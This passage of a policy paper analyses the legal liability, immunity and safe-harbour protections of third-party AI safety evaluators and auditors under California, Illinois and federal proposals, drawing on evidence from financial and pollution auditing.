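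Reports differ on when the register will open. The statute gives the agency until 1 January 2029, but on 18 September 2026 Governor Gavin Newsom signed an executive order, N-9-26, that brought some deadlines forward. The article on Mondaq gives two dates for the register, 1 May and 1 December 2027. December is more likely, because the article's list of deadlines assigns May to the rules for IVOs and December to the register, and the article describes the deadlines as moving up by about a year. The ban on unregistered audits would still start in 2029, because an executive order cannot change a date set by statute.

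Both laws also define "covered" audits narrowly, as audits of the internal controls, processes or systems that a company needs to comply with state law. A test of whether a model can help make a biological weapon might not count, so an evaluator such as METR might do much of its current work without registering.

Illinois has gone further by making audits compulsory. Under its Senate Bill 315, large frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must hire an outside auditor every year, starting in 2028. Auditors get all the materials they reasonably need, and must report whether the developer has substantially complied, where it fell short and how good its internal controls are. The lead auditor certifies the results by signing the report. The state's attorney general and its emergency management agency can read the report, and the public gets a summary. The California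 Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026) describes these requirements and compares them with California's bill.

The committee's account of SB 315 includes no protection for the auditor. Compulsory audits may increase the auditor's exposure to liability, because the Restatement sets out a wider duty of care for information that the law requires. A person in Chicago who is injured by a model could argue that the legislature ordered the audits for people like them. The auditor would answer that its duty is to report on compliance, not to guarantee that the model is safe.

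Accountants who audit AI developers may have more protection from liability than other auditors. Under an older Illinois law, a licensed accountant is liable to someone other than the client only for fraud, or if the accountant knew that the client mainly wanted the work to benefit or influence that person. If courts applied this law to AI audits, a large accounting firm would have a defence that a specialist AI evaluator lacked, even though the evaluator probably understood the model better. Illinois could remove this difference by applying the same liability rule to everyone who performs the audits.

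A federal system could replace some of these arrangements. In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released a draft bill, the Great American AI Act, that would require large developers to retain an IVO licensed by a federal centre for checks twice a year. The centre could suspend or revoke licences and refer audit findings to the US attorney general.

### Licences and state assignment

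In his executive order, Newsom also asked four outside experts to advise on stronger laws. Their report, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, came out on 16 November. According to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*, licensed IVOs would turn the state's safety standards into test procedures, assess models continuously and give regulators their unredacted findings. Officials could order an immediate shutdown if they had compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophe, and the developer could challenge the order in court.

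CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* adds that the state could revoke the licence of an auditor that lost its independence or expertise. The report also recommends that California consider having officials assign auditors to developers, rather than letting developers pick their own. None of this is binding until the legislature acts. The governor's announcement, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026), describes the new duties and powers but does not mention who would pay if a licensed auditor made a mistake.

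There is good evidence for assigning auditors, though it comes from factories. In the Indian state of Gujarat, industrial plants used to hire and pay the firms that checked their pollution. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) ran a two-year experiment in which some plants instead got a randomly assigned auditor, paid a fixed fee from a central fund. Other inspectors repeated some of these auditors' measurements to check them. The assigned auditors were 80 per cent less likely to report falsely that a plant met the pollution standard, and the plants cut their pollution.

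The experiment changed several things at once, so it can't show how much assignment alone achieved. Repeat measurements probably mattered a lot, but they are harder in AI, where two competent evaluators can disagree about what the same test shows. California would do well to copy both the assignment and the repeat measurements.

The threat of revoking a licence is less reliable when there are few auditors. When Arthur Andersen, Enron's auditor, collapsed in 2002 after a criminal conviction that the Supreme Court later overturned, only four large accounting firms remained. In 2005 KPMG admitted to helping clients evade taxes, and prosecutors agreed not to try the firm in return for $456 million and other conditions. Many believed that the fear of being left with three large firms influenced the prosecutors' decision. If only a handful of organisations can audit frontier AI developers, as Fathom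 believes, California will hesitate to shut one down. Fines, suspensions of individual auditors and compulsory repeat audits would be easier to use.

State assignment would also make immunity more pressing. An auditor hired by a developer can ask for an indemnity or a cap on its liability before taking the job. If the state assigns the auditor, the developer has no reason to offer either and may want to keep the option of suing. The auditor would need insurance, an indemnity from the state or a rule in the licensing law that protects auditors who act in good faith.

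The state probably couldn't rely on the courts to create an immunity for independent verification organisations (IVOs). A California court that followed *Rina* would probably deny it because officials, not IVOs, would order shutdowns. IVOs would have more freedom than the ship certifier in that case, since they would design their own tests, but they still couldn't punish anyone. The stock-exchange cases offer a slightly better argument for immunity, since exchanges also turn broad legal duties into detailed rules. But those cases concern powers under federal law, and a state court wouldn't have to extend them to a state licence.

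### What should a certificate be worth?

According to *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), the version of SB 813 that protected certified developers resembled a proposal by the policy writer Dean Ball, who published *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* in 2025 and now works at OpenAI. He proposed that the government license private regulators. Developers that chose to submit to one would be protected from lawsuits over harm that customers caused by misusing their models. A developer would lose this protection if it was reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent. The government could revoke the licence of a regulator that ignored violations.

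Ball's exceptions are wider than those in the March 2025 bill, which made an exception only for intentional misconduct, so his plan would leave developers with more reason to be careful. He can also argue that developers would accept much closer inspection in return for legal certainty. But someone injured by a developer's ordinary carelessness would still bear the loss, and private regulators competing for developers' business would have a reason to be lenient. The Senate committee warned of this race to the bottom in its analysis.

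Gillian Hadfield, a law professor who was one of Newsom's four advisers, has proposed a market in regulation that does not depend on protection from lawsuits. In *Regulatory Markets* (2023), she and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, suggested that governments set the results they want and license private regulators to achieve them. Developers would have to hire one of these regulators but could choose which. Competition should push the regulators to find better and cheaper methods than a government agency would.

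Licensing private regulators works best where the government can quickly see whether they are doing their job. Officials could count the crashes of self-driving cars under each regulator, for example, but they cannot wait for several AI catastrophes to find out which regulator was too lenient. Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2023) modelled such a market mathematically and found another problem. If the government pays regulators only for catching unsafe developers, developers adjust their behaviour to how closely the regulators look, and regulators stop investing in better methods. Bova and colleagues recommend paying regulators unless they miss something they should have caught. That condition is close to the standard that negligence law already applies to auditors, so immunity would remove a penalty that the market may need.

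The November recommendations borrow from Hadfield's model, with the state setting standards and licensed bodies devising the tests. If officials also assigned the auditors, developers could no longer choose a lenient one, but auditors would have less reason to improve their methods to attract clients. That is probably a good trade for frontier AI, because there are too few developers and auditors for much healthy competition anyway.

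Software companies have been wary of any compulsory audits. Their trade association, BSA, has argued that legislators should rely on companies' own impact assessments while standards for outside audits are still immature. The lack of standards is a problem for auditors as much as for companies, but standards often develop through practice. American accountants adopted their first general auditing standards in 1948, about fifteen years after Congress began to require audits of companies selling shares to the public. Self-assessment is also a poor substitute for an outside audit in the cases that worry people most, where the company has a strong reason to release the model.

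Four other industry associations, including the California Chamber of Commerce and TechNet, wrote in a letter opposing an earlier version of AB 1405 that auditors should face "reputational and legal consequences for their misconduct, negligence, if not ethical violations". They would presumably oppose giving auditors immunity. Their position has some merit, since a developer must give the auditor its secrets, but the companies they represent would also be the most likely to sue over an unwelcome report.

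The Institute for Law and AI, a legal research group, has raised the possibility that insurers could replace auditors hired by developers. Because insurers pay for accidents, they have a direct reason to inspect their customers well, which auditors chosen by the developer lack. The classic example is Hartford Steam Boiler, which has insured and inspected American boilers since 1866.

However, insurers care only about losses they cover, and they may be unable to cover a catastrophe. They also don't always inspect much. Abraham and Schwarcz (2022), in *The Limits of Regulation by Insurance*, argued that insurers often do little to reduce risk because it is cheaper to charge more, cap the payout or exclude the danger. Boiler explosions were frequent enough for an insurer to learn what caused them, but an AI insurer would at first know little more about frontier models than its customers told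 it, and might end up hiring the same few evaluators.

Insurers who inspect their customers have also asked for immunity. In 1964 the Supreme Court of Illinois held an insurer liable for careless safety inspections after a construction hoist fell with workers on board. Insurers warned that they would stop inspecting if every visit could lead to a lawsuit, and several states, including Pennsylvania, passed laws to protect them. An AI insurer would probably ask for the same protection. A legislature would have less reason to refuse an insurer than an ordinary auditor, provided that the insurer still had to pay victims under the developer's policy.

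## Claims by developers against their evaluators

The company an evaluator tested may be its most determined opponent, since it can afford a long case and usually sees a damaging report before anyone else. No frontier developer seems to have sued a safety evaluator yet, but a legal dispute can hurt a small organisation even without a court judgment. In 2025 OpenAI subpoenaed several nonprofits that had criticised it, as part of its litigation with Elon Musk. One was the Midas Project, a watchdog group. Its founder, Tyler Johnston, later said the subpoena had made it very hard to get insurance.

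The claims a developer can bring depend heavily on whether the evaluator signed a contract. METR and Apollo agreed to keep information confidential in exchange for access, while a graduate student who tests a public chatbot has agreed only to its terms of service.

### What the developer has to prove

Breach of contract is the simplest claim. The developer must show that the evaluator broke a term of a valid agreement and that the breach caused a loss. Good faith is no defence, and free speech is a weak defence for an evaluator who promised secrecy. In *Cohen v. Cowles Media* (1991), the US Supreme Court held that free speech did not protect two newspapers that had promised a source anonymity and then named him.

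Terms of service are contracts too, and they often forbid red-teaming, which means attacking a system to find its flaws. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor et al., 2024) found that the terms of OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and others prohibited much of this research, including attempts to bypass a model's safeguards. An outsider still has fair defences, because the developer must show that the test caused it a loss, and a few hundred questions to a chatbot cost the developer almost nothing. The Consumer Review Fairness Act of 2016 also voids standard terms that stop individuals from publishing a "performance assessment" of a product. However, the Act does not protect the test itself, and it excludes contracts with independent contractors, so it would not help most hired evaluators.

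To prove trade-secret theft, a developer must show that the information was valuable because it was secret, that the developer took reasonable steps to protect it, and that the evaluator either obtained it improperly or disclosed it despite a duty of secrecy. An evaluator working inside the company has that duty. A careless leak may be enough for a civil claim, because the federal statute depends on what the evaluator had reason to know, not on intent to harm. Outsiders usually have no duty of secrecy, and they may lawfully work out a secret by studying a product. It is less clear whether they may trick a chatbot into revealing its hidden instructions, which OpenEvidence, a medical AI company, called theft in a 2025 lawsuit against a competitor. Federal law protects anyone who discloses a secret in confidence to an official or a lawyer solely to report a suspected violation of law.

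The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act allows claims for unauthorised access, but the Supreme Court held in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021) that people who are allowed to open a file do not break the Act by using it for a forbidden purpose. Violating a chatbot's usage policy therefore probably does not break the Act by itself. Returning after a ban is riskier. In 2016 the federal appeals court that covers California held that Power Ventures broke the Act by continuing to access Facebook after Facebook told it to stop. A researcher who opens a second account after a suspension could face the same argument.

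Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act forbids people to bypass technical locks on copyrighted works. A developer suing under it must show that the evaluator bypassed a measure that effectively controls access to such a work, and it is unclear whether a model's safety filter qualifies. In October 2024 the Librarian of Congress refused researchers' request for an exemption for work on generative AI, after the Copyright Office concluded that their difficulties came mainly from sources other than section 1201, such as the companies' own terms. Evaluators can cite that conclusion to argue that they do not need an exemption.

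Defamation requires a false statement of fact that damages the developer's reputation. A court would probably treat a frontier developer as a public figure in a dispute about safety, so the company would also have to prove that the evaluator knew the statement was false or seriously doubted it. The Supreme Court applied that standard to a product test in *Bose v. Consumers Union* (1984). A magazine had written that instruments heard through Bose's loudspeakers seemed to wander "about the room". The trial judge found this false because the sound moved along the wall, and awarded Bose about $115,000. The Supreme Court ruled for the magazine, fourteen years after the review appeared, because the reviewer had chosen his words badly but had not knowingly lied.

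Most American states have anti-SLAPP laws to end such cases sooner. SLAPP stands for "strategic lawsuit against public participation", a suit meant to silence critics. In California, if a defendant shows early on that a claim arises from speech on a public issue, the plaintiff must show that the claim has a realistic chance of success. Otherwise, the judge strikes it out and the plaintiff pays the defendant's legal fees. The procedure does not apply to federal claims, so a developer can partly avoid it by suing under federal laws on hacking, copyright or trade secrets.

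The table gives a rough view of how strong each claim would be.

| Developer's claim | Against an evaluator with a contract | Against an outsider |
|---|---|---|
| Breach of contract | Strong if the evaluator reveals anything confidential | Weak unless the developer can prove a loss |
| Trade-secret theft | Strong after a leak | Weak, unless tricking a model is improper |
| Unauthorised access | Weak if the test stayed within the agreed limits | Weak at first, stronger after a ban |
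| Copyright circumvention | Weak, because the developer gave permission | Uncertain |
| Defamation | Weak if the mistake was honest | Weak if the mistake was honest |

### Who decides what gets published

A contract gives the evaluator permission to test but restricts what it can publish. The developer rarely needs to sue, since it can remove a passage before publication. METR disclosed in its August 2025 report on GPT-5 that OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to review and approve the text, and that no other report on METR's website had needed such approval. METR's 2026 agreement with Anthropic, which allows redactions but no veto, is better for readers because it limits disputes to particular passages. A developer with the right to approve the whole text can block a report without giving a reason.

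People who test models for a reward may have less freedom to speak publicly. In July 2026, OpenAI (2026) doubled its reward to $50,000 for a "universal jailbreak", a method that defeats its whole set of biological safety questions. Testers must apply and sign a non-disclosure agreement. Such an agreement is sensible for instructions that might help somebody make a weapon, but it might also stop a tester who thought OpenAI had fixed the flaw badly from saying so in public.

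A statute could override part of such a contract. Anthropic has given members of Congress a draft bill that would require registered evaluators to report certain imminent risks to the Commerce Department within 72 hours, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026). A developer could hardly win damages for a report that the law required. But the evaluator would only have a duty to tell the government, so the contract might still prevent it from warning the public.

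### X sues a critic

The social media platform X used these claims against an outside nonprofit, the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), which studies online hate and had reported that X tolerated hate speech and misinformation. X sued in July 2023, accusing CCDH of a "scare campaign" to drive away advertisers, according to Kolodny in *Lawsuit filed by Elon Musk’s X against non-profit CCDH thrown out*. CCDH's head, Imran Ahmed, was later one of the five people the State Department barred.

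X claimed that CCDH had broken the platform's terms of service by scraping posts, or collecting them automatically. It also claimed that CCDH had broken the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act by using a borrowed login to Brandwatch, a service that analyses social media, and had interfered with X's contract with Brandwatch. X sought at least tens of millions of dollars for lost advertising. It did not sue for defamation, which would have required it to prove that CCDH's reports were false.

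Judge Charles Breyer dismissed the whole case in *X Corp. v. Center for Countering Digital Hate Ltd* (2024), writing that it was "about punishing the Defendants for their speech". X could not recover its lost advertising revenue through a contract claim because advertisers had left over what the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH) said in its reports, not how it collected the posts. The hacking claim failed because X had not shown technical harm, such as damaged data. The judge struck out the state-law claims under California's anti-SLAPP statute. Knight First Amendment Institute's *Federal Judge Dismisses Elon Musk's X Corp.'s Lawsuit Against Nonprofit Researchers* describes a brief in which the institute and other groups had similarly argued that companies should not use contract claims to recover for harm to their reputation.

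X appealed. Nayar, writing for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, reports that the group and several other organisations asked the appeals court to uphold the dismissal. No ruling on the appeal seems to have been reported.

CCDH does not seem to have published its legal bill, but the court record lists six lawyers from two firms on its side. It took nearly eight months to win in the trial court and then had to defend the appeal. The anti-SLAPP statute entitles it to recover fees for the state-law claims but not for the hacking claim. X sued another critic, the media watchdog Media Matters, in Texas in 2023, and a judge there refused to dismiss the case. Few AI evaluators could survive legal fees like those of Media Matters, which the New York Times reported in 2025 had reached about $15 million, some of it from fights with government investigators.

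A company that loses a lawsuit can also change its terms to strengthen later claims. Since November 2024, X's terms have required users to sue and be sued in Texas, and have set damages of $15,000 for every million posts that someone collects in a day above the first million. Fixing the sum in advance would help X avoid having to prove its loss. An AI developer could write similar terms for tests it forbids, although judges refuse to enforce such a sum if it is really a penalty.

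The CCDH ruling would help an outsider who tests a public chatbot and publishes the results. It would help an evaluator who broke a promise of secrecy much less, because if the evaluator revealed a training method, the developer could point to a direct loss unrelated to its reputation.

### The safe harbour that researchers proposed

Longpre and colleagues want developers to promise in advance not to bring such cases. Their two-part proposal covers outsiders who test publicly released systems.

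In the legal part, the company would promise not to threaten or bring legal action over good-faith research that follows its disclosure rules. It would treat the research as authorised under the hacking law, give up claims under section 1201, and waive any conflicting terms of service. If someone else sued the researcher, the company would confirm publicly that the research was in good faith.

Under the technical part, the company would make reasonable efforts not to suspend researchers' accounts, offer an appeal when it did, and restore accounts it had suspended wrongly. It could not restrict research merely because the results might hurt its interests.

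In return, researchers would test only the systems the company had listed, report flaws promptly, and keep details confidential for an agreed period, usually 90 days. They would avoid harming users or destroying data. If they came across other people's data, they would stop, report it and delete every copy. The company could not be the sole judge of good faith. Researchers who relied on the safe harbour might have to justify their conduct afterwards, in court if necessary.

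There is better evidence that developers suspend researchers' accounts than that they sue researchers. Longpre and colleagues knew of researchers whose accounts OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection or Midjourney had suspended. Midjourney repeatedly suspended an artist who had shown that its image generator could reproduce scenes from films. Longpre and colleagues admit that their sample is skewed because it leaves out people whom the risk had already scared away. At a workshop described in Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations* (2024), the lawyer Harley Geiger said that real examples of abandoned research would help the case for legal protection.

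Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (2025), a policy brief by several of the same researchers, asks policymakers to make a safe harbour a top priority. More than 350 researchers and advocates had signed an open letter calling for one. But a company's promise cannot prevent a criminal charge. Since 2022 the US Justice Department has told its prosecutors not to charge good-faith security research as hacking. This policy does not necessarily apply to all AI research, according to Ilona Cohen, a lawyer at the security company HackerOne, who is quoted in CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research*. A test for racial bias, for example, may have nothing to do with security.

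Brundage and colleagues would extend the protection to professional auditors, who might otherwise refuse to examine the riskiest systems because one lawsuit could cost far more than they own. The proposal rejects blanket immunity and would require auditors to work under published rules, disclose flaws responsibly, not take or misuse sensitive information, and break no other law. In a dispute, the auditor would have to show that it had met these conditions. Developers could promise most of this protection by contract without new legislation, so an evaluator negotiating access should ask for it.

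### What developers have adopted

OpenAI has moved furthest towards the proposal. After reading an early draft, it widened its safe harbour to cover academic research on model safety. As of November 2025, its bug bounty rules promise legal protection for research on "model issues", including jailbreaks, although OpenAI pays no reward for most of this research. Researchers must keep vulnerability details confidential until OpenAI authorises release, which it aims to do within 90 days. This target is weaker than the fixed period that Longpre and colleagues wanted, because a researcher whose permission came late would have to stay silent or lose legal protection.

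Anthropic's protection is narrower. Under its *Responsible Disclosure Policy*, Anthropic promises not to sue people who look for security flaws in good faith, but it decides what counts as good faith at its "sole determination". The policy also excludes red-teaming of Anthropic's models, though the company invites reports of jailbreaks by email. The exclusion leaves a student who tests Claude from home without that promise, which is odd given that Anthropic gives METR employee-like access. The bug bounty rules that Anthropic published in May 2026 kept both restrictions, more than two years after Longpre and colleagues criticised the one on good faith.

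Other developers offered evaluators only partial protection in 2024, according to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*. Cohere allowed adversarial tests but did not explicitly promise legal protection. Meta protected only traditional security research and decided for itself whether researchers had acted in good faith.

HackerOne (2026), which runs bug bounty programmes for other companies, launched a standard safe harbour for AI research in January 2026, so developers no longer need to write their own terms. A company that adopts it agrees not to sue over good-faith tests, including those that bypass technical safeguards, and waives conflicting terms of service. The *AI Research Safe Harbor Statement* does not protect people who demand payment for their findings or copy a system to build a competing product. HackerOne's announcement named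 no frontier developer as an adopter. Anthropic runs its bounty programme through HackerOne, but the programme's May 2026 rules used Anthropic's own, narrower wording.

### Why developers want to keep the threat

Developers have serious reasons to keep the right to sue. Once somebody publishes a universal jailbreak, anyone can use it until the developer fixes the flaw. An evaluator who has read internal code could save a competitor months of work by sharing it, and a hostile evaluator might be working for that competitor. Governments can license evaluators and fine or prosecute those who misuse their access, but a company can only sue them or deny them access.

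However, lawsuits are a poor way to control the most dangerous people. Anonymous attackers ignore them, and a small nonprofit could not compensate a developer for the loss of a training method. The threat of a lawsuit mainly deters researchers with salaries and reputations, most of whom would follow the disclosure rules anyway. A developer would give up little by adopting the legal safe harbour, because it could still sue anyone who broke those rules.

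Protecting accounts from suspension would be a greater burden on developers. A suspension takes seconds and can stop an attack in progress. If developers had to spare everyone who claimed to be a researcher, attackers would claim it too. Longpre and colleagues suggest that universities or other trusted bodies could approve researchers in advance and take responsibility for any misuse. Alternatively, the developer could suspend an account first and review the decision on appeal. For research on weapons, suspension followed by a quick independent appeal seems better, because the developer keeps its fastest defence and an honest researcher loses access for days rather than permanently.

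### A leak and a wrong finding under the safe harbour

Two of the five acts involve a dispute between the evaluator and the developer. In the first, an evaluator working at the developer's office carelessly emails a trade secret to the wrong address. The safe harbour of Longpre and colleagues would not apply, because it covers only tests of public systems. An auditor protected under Brundage and colleagues' conditions might argue that the leak was neither theft nor misuse, but would still have to show that it followed best practice, which is hard to do after handling a secret carelessly. The developer should probably be able to sue, since the evaluator was the one who could have prevented the leak.

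Good faith is harder to judge when an outsider finds a leak in the model itself. A researcher might get a chatbot to print another customer's medical records. The rules require her to delete every copy, but without one she can't prove her finding if the developer denies it. If she keeps one encrypted file as evidence, she breaks the rules even though she is honest by any ordinary standard. A safe harbour could let her deposit the file with a neutral third party.

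The other act is reporting a damaging finding that turns out to be wrong. An evaluator might report that a model gave dangerous answers in 40 of 100 tests because the evaluator's scoring software wrongly counted 30 refusals as dangerous. Defamation law already protects such an honest mistake, but a safe harbour could spare the evaluator the cost of proving its honesty in court. A promise not to sue over "research" might not cover a press release about it, so the safe harbour should mention publication.

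Red-teamers also deliberately look for failures, which can make honest work seem rigged. If a model gives a dangerous answer 1 per cent of the time, a tester who tries 200 times has an 87 per cent chance of seeing at least one. A report that shows only that answer is accurate but misleading. X made a similar complaint about Media Matters, alleging that the group had kept refreshing a feed until advertisements appeared beside extremist posts. In an older case, the carmaker Suzuki said Consumers Union had changed a driving test until a Suzuki car tipped up. A federal appeals court held in 2002 that a jury could treat this as evidence of deliberate falsehood, and the parties settled two years later without payment. An evaluator can protect itself by publishing how many attempts it made and what it changed between them, and by sending the developer a draft. If the developer points out a real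 error and the evaluator publishes it anyway, the evaluator's claim to good faith becomes much weaker.

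## How legal status affects trust among developers and the public

Assessors need the trust of both developers and the public. Developers will show little to an assessor they don't trust with their secrets, and a report will change few minds if the public doesn't trust its verdict. Something that earns one group's trust can reduce the other's. For example, most developers would give access to an evaluator that had never embarrassed a developer, but outsiders would wonder why it never had.

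Arguments about immunity usually rest on at least one of these premises:

1. Developers give more access to people they can punish for leaks.
2. The public believes assessors who have to answer for their mistakes.
3. Assessors whom nobody can sue are freer to report bad news.

Supporters of liability rely on the first two claims, and supporters of immunity rely on the third. All three are about how people behave, so evidence could settle them. Most of the evidence comes from accounting, pollution control and weapons inspection, because AI audits are too new to have produced much.

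### Do developers open up only to people they can sue?

METR's case seems to support the idea that developers prefer auditors they can punish. METR agreed to keep Anthropic's secrets, and Anthropic could sue it for breaking that promise. METR's staff now have roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk teams.

Developers will sometimes give special access to a body they could hardly sue. A developer would struggle to win damages from the British government over a leak, yet the government's AI Security Institute (AISI) has tested models with the developers' filters against cyberattacks switched off, which no ordinary customer can do. Legal status may still matter to developers, though, because a government can offer them things that a nonprofit can't, such as influence over future rules.

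Developers can also punish outside evaluators more quickly than by suing them. Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026) notes that Anthropic and OpenAI can limit evaluators' access and forgo their evaluations. Immunity from lawsuits wouldn't prevent that. Only a law compelling access would, as it does for chemical plants. Developers would therefore have most reason to worry about evaluators' immunity when they couldn't refuse them access.

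Matt O'Shaughnessy of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, told Jefferson Public Radio that organisations tend to do the minimum when they undergo an assessment only to satisfy the law, and that assessors then find it harder to win support for deeper changes. A developer could, for example, hand over every document a statute lists and volunteer nothing else.

### Auditors' warnings after Congress limited their liability

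Financial auditing offers the best tests of whether protected assessors speak more freely. An auditor that seriously doubts whether a company can stay in business must say so in its report, in a going-concern warning. Managers dread these warnings because lenders and suppliers may pull out. But if the auditor gives no warning and the company goes bankrupt, investors may sue the auditor.

The Private Securities Litigation Reform Act of 1995 made investor lawsuits against auditors harder to bring as class actions, and generally limited an auditor's liability to its own share of the blame. Auditors gave fewer warnings afterwards, the opposite of what we would expect if fear of lawsuits had kept them quiet.

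*The 1995 Reform Act and Auditor Litigation* (Geiger, 2001) summarises research by Geiger and K. Raghunandan on 383 listed companies that filed for bankruptcy between 1991 and 1998. After the Act, auditors were less likely to have given a warning in their last report before the bankruptcy, even though the Act had turned the duty to warn from a professional standard into law. The comparison allowed for each company's size and how much trouble it was in.

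Two further studies had similar results. *Going-concern opinions in the "New" legal environment* (Geiger and Raghunandan, 2002) examined 1,871 financially stressed companies and found that warnings became rarer between 1992–93 and 1996–97, and rarer still by 1999–2000. *Auditor decision-making in different litigation environments* (Geiger, Raghunandan and Rama, 2006) examined 694 companies that went bankrupt between 1991 and 2001 and found the sharpest drop at the six largest accounting firms.

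These studies share a weakness that Lennox and Li (2012) point out in similar research in *The consequences of protecting audit partners' personal assets*. The Act applied to every American auditor of listed companies, so there was no unaffected group for comparison. The large accounting firms also changed their legal form at about the same time, which protected their partners' personal wealth. Either change could have made auditors less careful.

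*State Liability Regimes within the United States and Auditor Reporting* (2013) largely avoids that problem by comparing states. California's Supreme Court reduced auditors' liability to outsiders in *Bily* (1992), and New Jersey's legislature did the same in 1995. Auditors in both states then became less likely to warn about struggling companies, compared with auditors of similar companies elsewhere. Nationwide, auditors also gave more warnings in states where outsiders could sue them more easily.

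Fewer warnings need not mean worse audits, since some warnings are false alarms about companies that survive. Samples of only bankrupt companies can't show whether auditors also raised fewer false alarms. *There's No Place Like Home*, a study of auditors' reporting, cautions that a warning is not always a sign of an independent auditor or a good audit, and notes that auditors warn before only about half of bankruptcies. Still, the American results are hard to reconcile with the idea that less liability makes auditors bolder.

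The threat of lawsuits has continued to weaken. Honigsberg, Rajgopal and Srinivasan (2020), in *The Changing Landscape of Auditors' Liability*, found that since the 1995 Act shareholders have sued auditors less often and courts have dismissed more of the cases. Better audits do not fully explain the decline in lawsuits.

### British partners who protected their homes

Lennox and Li found no such harm in their own study of a different kind of protection, the limited liability partnership (LLP). Until 2001, most British accountants worked in partnerships with unlimited liability, so every partner could lose their home because of one partner's careless audit. That year the law began to allow LLPs, which protect the personal wealth of partners who did nothing wrong.

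Suppose a firm with assets of $50 million loses a case for $150 million. It loses the $50 million whether it is an ordinary partnership or a limited liability partnership (LLP). In an ordinary partnership, all the partners may have to pay the remaining $100 million themselves, while in an LLP only the negligent partner's personal wealth is at risk. Partners in an LLP therefore have less reason to check one another's work, but each has more reason to be careful, because careful work reliably protects their personal wealth.

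Lennox and Li collected 392,987 audits by 95 British firms between 1999 and 2008. In that period 38 of the firms became limited liability partnerships (LLPs), and the other 57 served as a comparison group. The firms that switched were no less likely afterwards to qualify a company's accounts or warn of trouble, and their clients' accounts showed no more signs of manipulated profits. They did take on a larger share of listed companies, which are riskier to audit.

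The study also bears on whether people trust auditors more when the auditors have more to lose. The firms that switched didn't lose market share or have to cut their fees. Their listed clients' share prices did not react significantly when the law passed or when the firm switched. Investors may not have noticed, and the firms' own assets remained exposed, but the results don't support the idea that readers of an audit report care much about the auditor's legal form.

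Some firms turned down the protection of a limited liability partnership (LLP), which left their partners' homes at some risk. An LLP must publish its accounts, and eight of the 11 unlimited firms that answered a questionnaire said that keeping their accounts private was an important reason not to switch.

A study of auditors in China by Firth and colleagues, which Lennox and Li discuss, found the opposite. Auditors in unlimited partnerships were more likely to qualify their reports than auditors in limited companies. One explanation is that a Chinese audit company protected even the negligent partner, whereas a British LLP protects only innocent partners. Lennox and Li also suggest that other safeguards on auditors were weaker in China.

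If the first explanation is right, liability works mainly by making the careless person pay. A law on AI audits could then protect researchers from paying for a colleague's mistake without making them careless about their own work. Protecting them from paying for their own carelessness would be riskier, whether through immunity, an indemnity or insurance. In *The Impact of Auditors' Liability Insurance on Audit Quality*, Xu and Zhang found that Chinese audit firms with more liability insurance did worse audits, apparently because they put less effort into them. This is a correlation, and firms that expect trouble may buy more cover, but it weakens the case for compulsory insurance unless insurers check evaluators' work.

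### Who is liable, and to whom

Whether the audited company is liable may matter more than whether the auditor is. Hyun Jong Park and colleagues studied an American rule that limits when an auditor can blame its client's negligence in a lawsuit by an outsider. Adopting the rule shifts liability towards auditors, and rejecting it shifts liability towards clients. According to the Translational Research Center's *Relative Liability Exposure for Negligence and Financial Reporting Quality* (2025), a summary of the study, companies in states that rejected the rule between 2000 and 2015 had to correct their published accounts less often. They also paid more for their audits, which suggests that they wanted more thorough ones. The researchers found no significant change in states that adopted the rule.

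This is consistent with the research on warnings, because Park's team measured a different outcome. Liability may affect whether an auditor warns about a failing company but have little effect on whether the company's books are accurate, since the company keeps them. For AI, the finding is a reason to be wary of safe harbours that protect developers, because a developer that must pay for the harm its model does has a reason to want a thorough audit.

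None of these auditors had anything like an inspector's immunity, so the studies compare more liability with less and can't show what happens when auditors have no liability. Researchers could also see which of thousands of companies failed, but nobody can yet compare an AI evaluator's warnings with hundreds of known outcomes.

Investors sue financial auditors mainly for missing problems, so liability pushes auditors towards giving warnings. An AI evaluator is more likely to be sued by the developer for giving a warning, so liability could discourage it from doing so.

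Suppose an evaluator sees a worrying result and thinks there is a 10 per cent chance the danger is real. If it stays silent about a real danger, victims will claim $5 million. If it gives a warning that proves wrong, the developer will sue, and the evaluator will win but spend $400,000 on lawyers. The table shows the average cost of each choice to the evaluator, excluding the cost of defending against the victims' claims.

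| Who can sue | Cost of staying silent | Cost of a warning |
|---|---|---|
| Victims and the developer; victims always win | $500,000 | $360,000 |
| Victims and the developer; victims win one case in five | $100,000 | $360,000 |
| Nobody | $0 | $0 |
| Only victims, who win one case in five | $100,000 | $0 |

If both developers and victims can sue an evaluator, but victims usually lose, the evaluator faces less legal risk by staying silent than by warning. Full immunity removes the legal risk of either choice. An evaluator that only victims can sue has a clear reason to warn, though it may warn too often. The American research therefore supports letting victims sue evaluators, but provides little evidence about letting developers sue them.

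### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

In the Gujarat experiment, pollution auditors became far more honest once plants no longer chose and paid them, which raises the question of whether pay and appointment matter more than liability. The old system's safeguards had seemed strict, since an auditor could check the same plant for only three years in a row and the regulator could decertify auditors for inaccurate reports.

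Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, found that the third-party audit system was largely corrupt. Under the existing arrangements, auditors falsely reported 29 per cent of readings as within the legal limit, and many of the false readings were just below it. Plants that reported paying for an audit paid about 24,000 rupees on average, less than it cost to take and analyse the samples properly, so some auditors had presumably never taken them.

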